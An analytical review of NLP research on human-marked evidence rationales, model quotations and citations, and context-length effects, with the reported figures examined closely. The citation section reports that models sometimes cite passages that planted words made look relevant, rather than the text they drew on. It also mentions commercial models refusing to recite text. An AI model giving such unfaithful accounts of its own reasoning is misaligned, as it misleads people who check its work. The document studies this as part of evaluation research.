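Sometimes the human-marked evidence and the model are both at fault. Carton and colleagues describe a FEVER claim that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human rationale omits the sentence that says the company belongs to the Wanda Group, so it gives no clear reason to reject the claim. But a model that selected that sentence itself still judged the claim true.

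Accuracy also depends on how the text is shortened. Carton and colleagues cut texts down to their rationales in two ways, either deleting the other words or replacing each with a placeholder. Both versions give a person the same information, but a BERT trained only on full texts was less accurate with placeholders on all three datasets they tested. The difference nearly disappeared after BERT had also trained on shortened texts, so it came from unfamiliar input, not missing information.

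Kamp and colleagues found no such difference between deleting and replacing words when they measured confidence instead of accuracy. They argue that sufficiency mainly reflects how strongly the unmarked words influence a model, and prefer to call it "contextual impact".

### What people can do with the marked sentences

Asking people to answer from the rationale tests the evidence without relying on a model, as the masked-passage test did for PALRACE. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, showed online workers the rationales for 100 of MultiRC's true-or-false items, with three workers judging each item. The majority answer was right 87% of the time, compared with 65% when workers saw a randomly chosen stretch of the passage and about 50% expected from guessing.

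Given only the marked sentences, BERT failed on 26% of the MultiRC items and people failed on 13%. Even if BERT failed on every item that people failed on, half of its errors were on items that people could answer from the marked sentences. Those errors are due to BERT rather than the evidence, whether it misread the sentences or could not handle the shortened text. The other half may come from insufficient evidence, but hard or mislabelled items could also be responsible, since Jain and colleagues did not test people on the whole passages. The comparison is approximate because people were tested on only 100 items and BERT's score comes from a larger set.

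When judging from a film review whether the critic liked the film, people reached 99% accuracy with the human rationales and 84% with the control, a random stretch about 30% as long as the review. Critics repeat their verdict, so almost any part conveys it. High accuracy from marked evidence is therefore impressive only if people do much worse with the same amount of unmarked text.

### Would other people mark the same words?

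Even a sufficient rationale reflects the choices of the people who marked it. ERASER reports their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as the guessing formula does:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. DeYoung and colleagues found values from 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for FEVER, with 0.73 for MultiRC, and consider all of them substantial or better. Some of these figures overstate agreement. For the Wikipedia questions, for example, they compared each person with a majority vote that included that person's own vote.

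Dasigi and colleagues compared the evidence that different people chose in QASPER and got an F1 of 71.6, counting shared paragraphs, figures and tables rather than words. Even specialists answering the same question about the same paper often chose somewhat different evidence.

Instructions can greatly change how much text people mark. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) gave online workers 100 short film reviews and 100 commonsense questions, with the correct answers, and varied only the instructions. Some workers had to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer, and they marked 21% of the words in the reviews and 20% in the commonsense questions. Others had looser instructions and examples in which whole phrases were marked, and they marked 45% and 38%.

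The stricter instruction also produced the highest agreement on the film reviews, though not on the commonsense questions. Adding examples to a vague instruction did not improve agreement.

Careless workers were a further problem. On the commonsense questions, about 17% of the annotations from the least selective pool had no marked words, even though the instructions warned that such annotations would be rejected. Among workers with a better record the share was 1.7%, but some of them still marked only the first word. Chiang and Lee eventually chose reliable workers by hand.

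They did not give a model the different markings as its only input, so the effect on G is unknown. It could be considerable, since people marked about twice as many words under one instruction as under the other, and Carton and colleagues found that omitting relevant words does more harm than adding irrelevant ones. The choice of instruction did affect how well the markings agreed with integrated gradients, a method that estimates which words a model's answer depends on. Agreement was 0.47 for people who followed the stricter instruction and 0.34 for those who had seen whole phrases marked.

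### Words, sentences or paragraphs

The datasets also differ in the smallest unit that people could mark. Here is how much the marked evidence changed each model's score compared with the full text. MultiRC, FEVER and E-SNLI give accuracy for a BERT that trained only on full texts, and the others give F1:

| Unit | Dataset | Average length of text | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | E-SNLI | 24 words | −15.8 |
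| One sentence | SQuAD | 155 words | +2.0 (DCN+), +4.4 (S-Reader) |
| Sentences | MultiRC | 336 words | +5.8 |
| Sentences | FEVER | 356 words | −0.8 |
| One sentence | NewsQA | 803 words | +11.7 |
| Paragraphs | QASPER, copied phrases | a research paper | +23.2 |

The gain mostly grows with the length of the text, so these results don't show that paragraphs make the best evidence. A model given a whole paper has a lot of text to search, but a model given two short sentences has nothing to search for, so cutting words can only remove information. FEVER is an exception, perhaps because BERT already got 90% right with the full text.

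Comparisons on the same texts are more informative. Jain and colleagues gave people random extracts of equal length, made up of either connected text or scattered words. On the film reviews, people were 84% accurate with connected text and 65% accurate with scattered words. On MultiRC the figures were 65% and 58%, a difference that could be due to chance with 100 items. Carton and colleagues trained models to select their own evidence before answering. On MultiRC, models that had to select complete sentences did about 1.5 points better than those that could pick single words. On FEVER, requiring complete sentences made no clear difference.

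Even a complete sentence can lack the name that a pronoun refers to, as in the album example. A paragraph usually supplies the name, but the model must still find the relevant sentence within it. If a model receives the right paragraph of a QASPER paper and copies the wrong phrase, it may have failed to find the right sentence, but the substitution test will count the error as a failure to interpret. Marking the decisive sentence in each paragraph, then running the test with the full paragraph and with the sentence alone, would show how many of these errors are search failures.

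## Comparing the evidence a model quotes with the evidence people marked

The substitution test shows whether a model answers better when given the evidence people marked, but not which text it finds on its own. Current language models can quote the text that supports an answer, so an experimenter can ask for quotations and compare them with the marked evidence. Elbakian and Carton did this with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and in separate runs they gave the models the marked evidence.

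They drew 300 random items from each of five datasets:

- MultiRC: is a proposed answer to a question about a short passage true or false?
- SciFact: does the abstract of a research paper support a claim, contradict it or say nothing about it?
- WikiAttack: does a comment by a Wikipedia editor contain a personal attack?
- Evidence Inference: according to a scientific article, did one treatment significantly increase an outcome compared with another, significantly decrease it, or neither?
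- HealthFC: does a clinical trial or a review of trials support a claim about health, refute it or leave it open?

### Seven ways of asking

Each model worked through the items under seven conditions:

- *Zero-shot*: the model gets instructions, the text and the question or claim.
- *Few-shot*: it also gets two worked examples for each possible answer.
- *Predict then explain*: it answers and then quotes its evidence.
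- *Explain then predict*: it quotes its evidence and then answers.
- *Evidence given*: it gets the human rationale as well as the full text.
- *Evidence given without document*: it gets the human rationale alone.
- *Evidence occluded*: it gets the text with the human rationale cut out.

The few-shot condition is the full-passage condition of the substitution test. The next-to-last is the gold-evidence condition in its strict form, and the last is the evidence-removed condition. These are the accuracies on MultiRC, the one reading-comprehension set among the five:

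| Condition | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 88.7% | 84.0% |
| Few-shot | 89.3% | 89.2% |
| Predict then explain | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Explain then predict | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Evidence given | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Evidence given without document | 82.7% | 79.7% |
| Evidence occluded | 66.3% | 66.6% |

Marked evidence did not help GPT-4 here. Its accuracy was 0.6 points below the few-shot condition when it received the marked evidence along with the passage, and 6.6 points below when it received only the marked sentences. The second drop is about 2.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the same dataset, BERT had gained about 6 points from the marked sentences. Apparently, having less text to search helps a weak model, but a strong model mostly loses useful context.

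People who saw only MultiRC's marked sentences scored 87% in the experiment by Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues. Some of GPT-4's errors in that condition may therefore come from marked sentences that don't give anyone enough information to answer the question.

Removing the marked sentences lowered GPT-4's score by 23 points, so many of its correct answers depended on them. It still got 66% right on true-or-false items, where random guessing would get 50%. The remaining sentences may have helped, or GPT-4 may have relied on general knowledge. Elbakian and Carton did not test it without a passage, which would have distinguished these explanations.

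On the other datasets, adding the marked evidence to the full text raised GPT-4's accuracy over the few-shot condition, from 73.3% to 94.7% on HealthFC, from 84.3% to 94.7% on SciFact, from 80.9% to 90.7% on Evidence Inference and from 77.7% to 81.3% on WikiAttack. The SciFact and WikiAttack gains are probably inflated, because people marked evidence for only some of the labels, so its presence alone narrows down the answer.

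### Four kinds of error

Elbakian and Carton took the wrong answers from the explain-then-predict condition and divided them by evidence recall, the share of the human rationale that the model had quoted. They then divided them again by the same model's answer in the evidence-given condition. This gives four groups, which the ferry passage can illustrate:

| Evidence recall | Answer once the model has the evidence | Name | Example |
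|---|---|---|---|
| low | right | retrieval issue | The model quotes the sentence about the sister and picks D. Shown the storm sentence, it picks B. |
| low | wrong | unexplainable | It quotes the sentence about the sister and picks D. Shown the storm sentence, it picks C. |
| high | right | confounding evidence | It quotes both sentences and picks D. Shown the storm sentence, it picks B. |
| high | wrong | misinterpretation | It quotes the storm sentence and picks C. Shown the sentence again, it still picks C. |

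GPT-4's errors fell into the groups like this:

| Dataset | Retrieval issue | Unexplainable | Confounding evidence | Misinterpretation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 5 | 10 | 9 | 17 | 41 |
| SciFact | 5 | 7 | 30 | 8 | 50 |
| WikiAttack | 0 | 5 | 26 | 46 | 77 |
| HealthFC | 40 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 55 |
| Evidence Inference | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| Total | 55 | 32 | 75 | 80 | 242 |

Evidence recall was high in 155 of the 242 errors, or 64%. Gemini 1.5's 265 errors split into 59, 50, 81 and 75, in the same order. Elbakian and Carton conclude that the models err more often by quoting too much or misreading the right text than by missing it. HealthFC is the clear exception, accounting for 40 of GPT-4's 55 retrieval issues.

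The researchers consider this helpful to people who check a model's work. A moderator who sees the right sentence next to the wrong verdict can correct the verdict, but has to read the whole document if the model quotes only irrelevant sentences.

Sorting the errors this way also corrects the substitution test. Supplying the evidence fixed 130 of GPT-4's errors (the retrieval issues and the confounding ones), and the substitution test would count all 130 as failures to locate the evidence. But in 75 of them, GPT-4 had already quoted the marked text. Liu and colleagues had found something similar when a model's answers improved after they highlighted the sentences it was already attending to.

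The name "confounding evidence" implies that the extra quotations caused the error, but nobody removed the extra text to see whether the answer changed. The distracting sentences are still in the document in the evidence-given condition. Rerunning the model with only those sentences deleted would test the explanation.

### Texts in which nobody marked anything

A more serious weakness of the totals is that they can count an error as high-recall when there was no evidence to find. Suppose GPT-4 calls a harmless comment an attack and quotes a few words as proof. Nobody marked any words in that comment, so precision is 0, but a scoring program will often set recall to 1 because GPT-4 missed no marked words.

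The averages suggest that this happened often. In GPT-4's WikiAttack errors, average recall was 0.92 and average precision 0.18. In its SciFact errors, average recall was 0.75, precision 0.12 and F1 only 0.11. Real overlap between the quoted and marked evidence could hardly produce such numbers, since even a model that quoted an entire ten-sentence abstract with one marked sentence would have a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18.

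If this reading is right, most of the 30 "confounding evidence" errors in SciFact involve claims that the abstract doesn't address. GPT-4 quoted text from the abstract anyway and called the claim supported or contradicted, then answered correctly when the experimenters had no evidence to show it. Mistaking irrelevant text for evidence is a different failure from finding the right sentence and being distracted by another.

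Leaving out SciFact and WikiAttack reverses the overall result. On the other three datasets, 70 of GPT-4's 115 errors had low recall and 45 had high recall, while 81 of Gemini 1.5's 129 errors had low recall and 48 had high recall. This low-recall majority depends on HealthFC, since on MultiRC alone GPT-4 had high recall in 26 of 41 errors. The totals therefore reflect the choice of datasets more than any general tendency of the models, and only the results for individual datasets are safe to interpret.

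### How firm the counts are

The MultiRC row, which matters most for reading comprehension, contains only 41 errors. If GPT-4 had answered many more MultiRC questions, the share of errors with high recall could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 76%. The Evidence Inference row contains 19 errors, which is too few to rank the four groups.

Elbakian and Carton don't say how much of the rationale a model had to quote for its recall to count as high. MultiRC rationales usually contain several sentences. If people marked two and GPT-4 quoted one, recall is 0.5, and the error could go in either half of the table. GPT-4's average recall in its MultiRC errors was 0.62, so a different cut-off might move many of them from one half to the other.

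Some answers must have changed by chance. GPT-4 ran at a temperature of 0.7 and Gemini at 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and at these settings a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. The worked examples also varied at random from item to item.

On MultiRC, supplying the evidence fixed 14 of GPT-4's 41 errors. With the evidence, GPT-4 made about 34 errors, 27 of them repeats, so the evidence turned at most 7 correct answers into errors. If the number was 7, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 7 would occur by chance roughly one time in five.

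The net gain may not be due to the evidence. GPT-4's accuracy was 2.6 points higher than in the explain-then-predict condition when it received the evidence, and 3.6 points higher when it answered before quoting. Having to quote first seems to have slightly lowered its accuracy on MultiRC, and may have caused some of the errors that the evidence appeared to fix.

The table also omits many answers. Elbakian and Carton accepted a quotation only if the exact string occurred in the text, and they excluded the 121 of 300 Evidence Inference articles and the 46 HealthFC documents for which GPT-4 produced no valid quotation. They suspect this happened because the documents were long and because they used the weaker GPT-4 Turbo for these two sets. A model that can't produce one genuine quotation may well have failed to find any relevant text, so the exclusions could hide such failures.

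The exclusions also affect measured accuracy. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 scored 80.9% in the few-shot condition and 88.8% when it quoted evidence before answering, but the second figure covers only 179 articles. Some of the apparent benefit of quoting may come from excluding harder articles.

HealthFC's English labels did not always match the experts' German verdicts, so Elbakian and Carton had GPT-4 propose new labels and then checked every item by hand. The correction was necessary, but GPT-4 was also one of the two models being tested, so it helped produce the labels used to score it.

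### Missed evidence and spare evidence

A model can have low evidence recall even when it has found enough evidence to answer correctly. Suppose the ferry passage also mentioned a notice at the ticket office saying that no boat can dock until the pier reopens. If a model quotes the notice instead of the storm sentence that people marked, its evidence recall is zero, although the notice is enough to justify answer B.

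Elbakian and Carton examined this by collecting all the answers with low recall, right or wrong, and checking what the same model did without the marked evidence and with it. GPT-4 had 369 such answers across the five datasets. By the counts in their two tables, about three quarters of these were correct. (The tables disagree slightly for Evidence Inference, so this is approximate.)

| What GPT-4 did on the same item | Answers | Their interpretation |
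|---|---|---|
| wrong without the evidence, right with it | 104 | retrieval issue |
| wrong without it, wrong with it | 28 | uninterpretable evidence |
| right without it, right with it | 223 | other evidence was available |
| right without it, wrong with it | 14 | other evidence was available |

The question was whether models miss evidence because they can't understand it. The second row shows that this was rare. GPT-4 got 132 items wrong without the evidence, and it got 104 of those right when given the evidence.

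Their other conclusion is that models mostly miss evidence when the text contains a substitute for it. The counts don't support this as an explanation, because GPT-4 could answer many items without the marked evidence whether it had quoted that evidence or not:

| Dataset | Low-recall items that GPT-4 got right without the evidence | All items that GPT-4 got right without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
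| MultiRC | 56 of 87 (64%) | 66% |
| SciFact | 35 of 67 (52%) | 63% |
| WikiAttack | 5 of 15 (33%) | 53% |
| HealthFC | 103 of 150 (69%) | 68% |
| Evidence Inference | 38 of 50 (76%) | 72% |

The first column is about the same as the second or lower. It should be clearly higher if models skipped the marked evidence because the text contained other evidence for the answer. Gemini 1.5 shows no clear difference either, with 67% overall against an expected 66%. A model that answers correctly without the marked evidence also may not have used other evidence in the text. GPT-4 may have learned in training whether a vitamin prevents colds, and on MultiRC a blind guess is right half the time.

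Low recall of the marked evidence does not reliably show that a model failed to find the relevant text. When GPT-4 answered correctly, it quoted on average only 38% of the marked evidence on HealthFC and 68% on MultiRC. Treating every low-recall answer as a failure to locate evidence would attribute that failure to hundreds of correct answers.

Models also differ from people in how much they quote. *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?* (2025) reports that, on reading-comprehension exercises, models tended to select fewer evidence sentences than experts did, often just one. Gemma2-27B had a precision of 86.4% and a recall of 78.3%. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) found that the model it tested on two other document collections highlighted too much, which kept precision between 37% and 46%. Recall was about 70%, though highlighting the whole document would have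 raised it to 100%.

On MultiRC, precision differed more than recall between GPT-4's right and wrong answers. Precision was 0.84 when GPT-4 was right and 0.63 when it was wrong, while recall fell only from 0.68 to 0.62, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Did the model use what it quoted?

The model generates the quotation too, so it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Elbakian and Carton acknowledge this by distinguishing *internal faithfulness*, which concerns what an explanation reveals about the process behind a prediction, from *external faithfulness*, which concerns whether a correct explanation is a sign of a correct prediction. They study only external faithfulness, which is enough for a moderator who wants to know which verdicts to distrust.

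Diagnosing an error requires knowing which text the model used to reach its answer. Calling an error a misinterpretation assumes that the model found the marked sentence and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The model might instead have reached its answer some other way and quoted the marked sentence because it looked relevant. A model that has misread the passage may also quote whatever supports its wrong answer, which makes the misreading look like a failure to find the evidence. Asking for the quotation first makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since one answer may already be more probable than the others before the model writes anything.

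Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested whether citations follow the wording of an answer. Models answered questions using five passages and cited one passage for each sentence. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from an answer sentence into a passage it had not cited, and ran the model again with everything else unchanged.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the words "Heath Ledger plays the" were added to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Such switches happened for 9% to 15% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles and for 3% on a set of web pages. The added words must have caused the switches, because rerunning the model with the original passages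 and settings would have reproduced its original output exactly.

These models are small. The rate could be too high, because four planted words can give a passage some real support for the answer, so citing it is not entirely unfaithful. It could also be too low, because a model may cite a passage it never used and still not be misled by the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three versions of the model that other researchers had trained with rewards for correct answers, and found no improvement.

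*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that faithfulness cannot be determined from a model's inputs and outputs alone. The researchers change the model's internal values to find the components that influence citations, then try to induce or suppress citations through those components. Planting words can catch some unfaithful citations without examining the model's internals, but no such test can prove that a particular quotation was faithful.

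### What newer models cite

In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which identifies text that supports a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which identifies text that affected the model's output. They study the corroborative kind and separate *response failure*, where the answer is wrong, from *citation failure*, where the answer is right but the cited evidence is incomplete.

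Their test gives a model about 20 short documents and counts only its first few citations, so citing everything doesn't help. Evidence recall for all answers and for correct answers appears separately, and from these one can calculate the recall for wrong answers:

| GPT-5.2 on | Correct answers | Recall when correct | Recall when wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ-M, yes-or-no questions about one document | 90.6% | 100% | 100% |
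| MuSiQue, questions that link facts from 2 to 4 documents | 68.6% | 87.0% | about 65% |

On BoolQ-M, GPT-5.2 answered more than 9% of the questions wrongly even though it cited the right document every time, so choosing the wrong document didn't cause these errors. The model may have misread the document or missed the right sentence among its 100 or so words. Some questions may also be faulty, since a language model had rewritten the passages with fictional names. On MuSiQue, wrong answers coincided with missing evidence much more often, so failing to find the relevant text probably accounts for more of the errors when a question needs several documents.

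*Evidence-based generation* is a stricter version of the same kind of test, with much longer texts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026), Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues number the lines of a text and require a model to return its answer with every line the answer depends on. They score the answer, the evidence, and both together. The evidence counts as correct only if the model cites all the marked lines, but they don't penalize extra lines.

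Their most natural long-text test uses MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. Each question comes with two to four marked facts from different articles. The experimenters joined those articles with 20 irrelevant ones, about 241,000 characters in all. They gave 50 questions to the first three models below and 200 to the others:

| Model | Answer right | All marked lines cited | Both |
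|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5% | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54% | 3% | 2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 48.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Banerjee and colleagues infer that models often answer correctly while citing only part of the evidence they need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 41 of the 50 questions correctly but cited all the marked lines for only 4 of those 41.

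But for the four models with the most right answers, complete citations were no more common among right answers than among wrong ones. The first three models together cited all the marked lines in 32 of their 123 right answers (26%) and 11 of their 27 wrong answers (41%). GLM-5.2 did so in 60 of its 177 right answers (34%) and 10 of its 23 wrong answers (43%). These differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that incomplete citations go with wrong answers. Nemotron is an exception, since all 11 of its complete citations came with right answers. GPT-OSS-120B cited all the marked lines in only 6 of its 200 answers, too few for a comparison. At least for the four stronger models, a missing line on this test is poor evidence that the model failed to find the relevant text.

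A likely reason is that news articles repeat facts, and a model gets no credit for citing a different sentence that states the same fact. Banerjee and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, which assumes that the marked evidence is complete and unambiguous. The citation format is not the cause, because all the leading models got both the answer and the lines right at least 98% of the time on an artificial test with short texts, unrelated filler and exactly two necessary facts.

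Asking for citations also changed the models' answers. Compared with asking only for an answer, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the news questions by 14 points and lowered GPT-OSS-120B's by 21. The errors an experimenter sorts by quoted evidence therefore differ somewhat from those the model makes in ordinary use.

### When a model already knows the missing line

Another experiment inserted two facts into excerpts from books. The primary line says, for example, that Stuart is vegan, and the secondary line says that brandade is a dish made with salted cod. The question is which character can't eat brandade. These are the rates at which five models cited each line, averaged over texts of different lengths:

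| Model | Primary line | Secondary line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |

Banerjee and colleagues treat the missing citations as retrieval failures, but Sonnet and GPT-4o may have left out text they didn't use. A model that learned in training what brandade contains doesn't need the secondary line. Omitting that line would accurately reflect what the model used, so its internal faithfulness would be high even though its evidence recall was low.

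A variant of the experiment suggests that this isn't the full explanation. In the variant, the secondary line contradicts common knowledge, for instance by stating that falafel contains minced lamb. Models can't know this beforehand, so if the explanation were complete, they should cite the line more often than a true one. On average, they cited it about 5 percentage points less often. Right answers fell only from 76% to 69%, perhaps because the text names just one character with a restricted diet, whom a model can guess without the secondary line.

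### Eleven papers at once, and two meanings of "retrieval"

In one condition of QASPER-MP, the version of QASPER with eleven papers at a time, the model gets all of them. In another, a separate search program first picks the three paragraphs that best match the question, and the model sees only those. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers from 0 to 1:

| Model | Answer score, eleven papers | Answer score, three paragraphs | Evidence F1, eleven papers | Evidence F1, three paragraphs |
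|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

Every model answered better when given all the papers than when given only three paragraphs, but its citations matched the human markings less well. Part of this is an artefact of scoring, because the answer scores cover the 38 questions that the paper answers, while the evidence scores also cover 12 that it doesn't, and models given three paragraphs declined to answer more often. A model given three paragraphs also has few wrong ones to cite. The human markings are themselves a modest standard, since people's choices of evidence in QASPER agreed with each other at an F1 of only about 0.72.

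A good citation can also score zero if it points to a paper's abstract. Abstracts often state the answer, but QASPER's annotators did not count them as evidence. In an early run, the search program's paragraphs came with their paper's title and abstract, and about 44% of the models' citations pointed to those titles and abstracts. Banerjee and colleagues then told the models to cite only the body of a paper and marked the gaps between paragraphs more clearly. Together, these changes raised the evidence F1 by 0.04 to 0.15.

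In the paper's title, "retrieval" means the work of the separate search program, and "reading" covers everything the language model does with the text it receives, including locating the relevant lines. The title therefore does not mean that models are bad at locating the relevant text but good at interpreting it.

On the news questions, the search program's ten best-matching pieces of text included at least one marked fact for 82% of questions, but every marked fact for only 19%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60%, 48% and 44% of the 50 test questions correctly from such pieces, compared with 86%, 82% and 78% from full articles. This comparison favours the full articles, because the search program had to look through all 609 articles, while the models given full articles always received the right ones and only 20 others. In QASPER-MP, where both conditions used the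 same eleven papers, the advantage of full text over the best version of the search was smaller, at 0.05 to 0.13 on the answer score.

A change to the search program alone also improved the answers. In a larger QASPER-MP test, the program searched about 281 papers, and the questions identified the right paper only by an author's name or a few words of its title. Most paragraphs contain neither. Adding each paper's title to its paragraphs in the search index raised the share of questions with all the evidence among the first ten results from 43.5% to 61.0%. It also raised GPT-5's score on answerable questions from 0.47 to 0.61, still below the 0.76 it reached with the eleven full papers.

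## When a longer text hurts although the evidence is found

Giving a model only the marked evidence shortens its input and removes the need to search, and the gain G − F includes both benefits. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that shortening the input can help a model substantially, even if it has already found the evidence.

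They started with short problems and made them long. They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the gap with up to 30,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) of essays by Paul Graham. There were four tasks:

- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. The evidence is the problem description, and the question part holds the four options.
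- GSM8K, arithmetic word problems. The evidence includes worked steps towards the answer.
- HumanEval, short programming exercises.
- VarSum, in which the evidence lists the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three of them.

To measure whether the model could locate the evidence, they asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure.

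Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly with 30,000 tokens of filler, the same number as with no filler. But its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%, a drop of 24.2 percentage points, or 38% of the original score. Du and colleagues incorrectly report this as a drop of 24.2%. Even if all 30 failed recitations had turned right answers into wrong ones, they would explain only 3 of the 24 points.

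Recitation did not hold up so well everywhere. On MMLU, Mistral-7B's recitation score fell by 29 points and its accuracy by 20. On VarSum, though, its recitation score fell by only one point, while its accuracy fell from 68% to 2%.

### Blank space, masks and evidence beside the question

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues tried three other arrangements. In one, whitespace replaced the essays. In another, they masked the filler, which means that the model could not attend to it at all, although the evidence and the question stayed as far apart as before. In the last, they put the whitespace at the very beginning, so that the evidence stood directly before the question. These are the changes in accuracy at 30,000 tokens, in points:

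| Model and task | Accuracy without filler | Essays | Whitespace | Masked filler | Whitespace first, evidence beside question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Llama, VarSum | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
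| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |
| Mistral, VarSum | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |

Every arrangement hurt both models on every task. On VarSum, moving the evidence next to the question reduced Llama's loss from 48 points to 20, so much of the harm came from the distance between them rather than the total length. Small differences in the table mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy without filler should be the same in all four experiments, but it ranges from 64.2% to 70.6%.

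Du and colleagues also gave the whitespace version to three commercial models. GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum, 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 lost 4 points on MMLU and gained 6 on GSM8K. Claude lost 6 points on GSM8K and 67.6 on MMLU, where it fell to 14.6%. Random guessing would have given 25%, so many of those answers were probably refusals or in the wrong format rather than wrong choices. The Claude results also need caution because the paper names the model as 3.5 in one place and 3.7 in another, and gives it identical figures for VarSum and HumanEval, which looks like a copying error. They did not test recitation on the commercial models, which sometimes refused to recite, so we don't know whether these models had found the evidence.

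### Search, distraction and length

A gold-evidence gain therefore has up to three parts. Two extra conditions between the full passage and the bare evidence can separate them:

| Input | Must the model search? | Is there distracting text? | Is the input long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: the whole text | yes | yes | yes |
| P: the whole text, with the evidence pointed out | no | yes | yes |
| E: the evidence within neutral filler of the same total length | no | no | yes |
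| G: the evidence alone | no | no | no |

Each step down the table removes one difficulty, so

G − F = (P − F) + (E − P) + (G − E)

where the three brackets are the gains from easier search, less distraction and a shorter input. Elbakian and Carton, who supplied the evidence both with and without its document, had P and G but no E.

For Llama on MMLU, F is 39.0%, E (with whitespace as the filler) is 43.0% and G is 63.2%. Under the ordinary substitution test, the 24.2-point gap between F and G would count as a locating loss. But 20.2 of those points are lost even when the filler is blank, which leaves 4 for search and distraction together. Across the eight combinations of model and task, the loss with whitespace is between a third and nearly nine tenths of the loss with essays.

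The steps don't separate the causes perfectly. Pointing out the evidence also tells the model what to ignore, so P − F includes some of the effect of distraction. And *SelfElicit* showed that highlighting can help a model that was already attending to the right sentences.

### Choosing the filler

This calculation depends on the filler being neutral, and whitespace may not be. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) gave MMLU questions to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, with 4,096 tokens of different fillers. It scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked filler and 36.0% with whitespace. The same amount of filler therefore lowered the score by anywhere from about 2 to 23 points, depending on its content. Thousands of blanks in a row are an unusual input, and this model evidently handles them badly. Llama, by contrast, did better with whitespace than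 with essays.

Masking has a different flaw. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with two other models, and scores fell again, by 11 to 18 points. Liu then masked the filler in a much simpler task, where the model has to find a code given in one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B almost always gave the right code. Masking that same text lowered its score by 46 points. Hiding irrelevant text can't make a search harder, so the mask itself must have caused the loss. Liu attributes it to the long gap that masking leaves in the position numbering, which did not occur in the model's training.

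Visible, neutral text is therefore the better control, and Liu recommends it for any claim about length. It would probably shrink the length effect in Du and colleagues' results, but by an unknown amount, because Liu did not test neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. The filler must also not contain a rival answer. In Liu's experiments with up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no other statement gave the river a code, and 25% to 52% when at least one did. But the question does not specify which code is right, so these errors are hardly failures to read.

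Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, placed a passage containing the answer among others, held the total length fixed at up to 128,000 tokens, and varied how many of the other passages were on the topic of the question without answering it. A few such passages caused most of the loss in performance. For Qwen2.5-7B on one dataset, making 10% of the other passages on-topic caused 58% of the loss seen when all of them were on-topic.

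Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering out misleading passages helps mainly because it shortens the text, which supports Du and colleagues. But this conclusion applies to filters that leave some misleading passages behind. Removing these passages did help substantially when almost none remained, and a gold-evidence condition removes them all.

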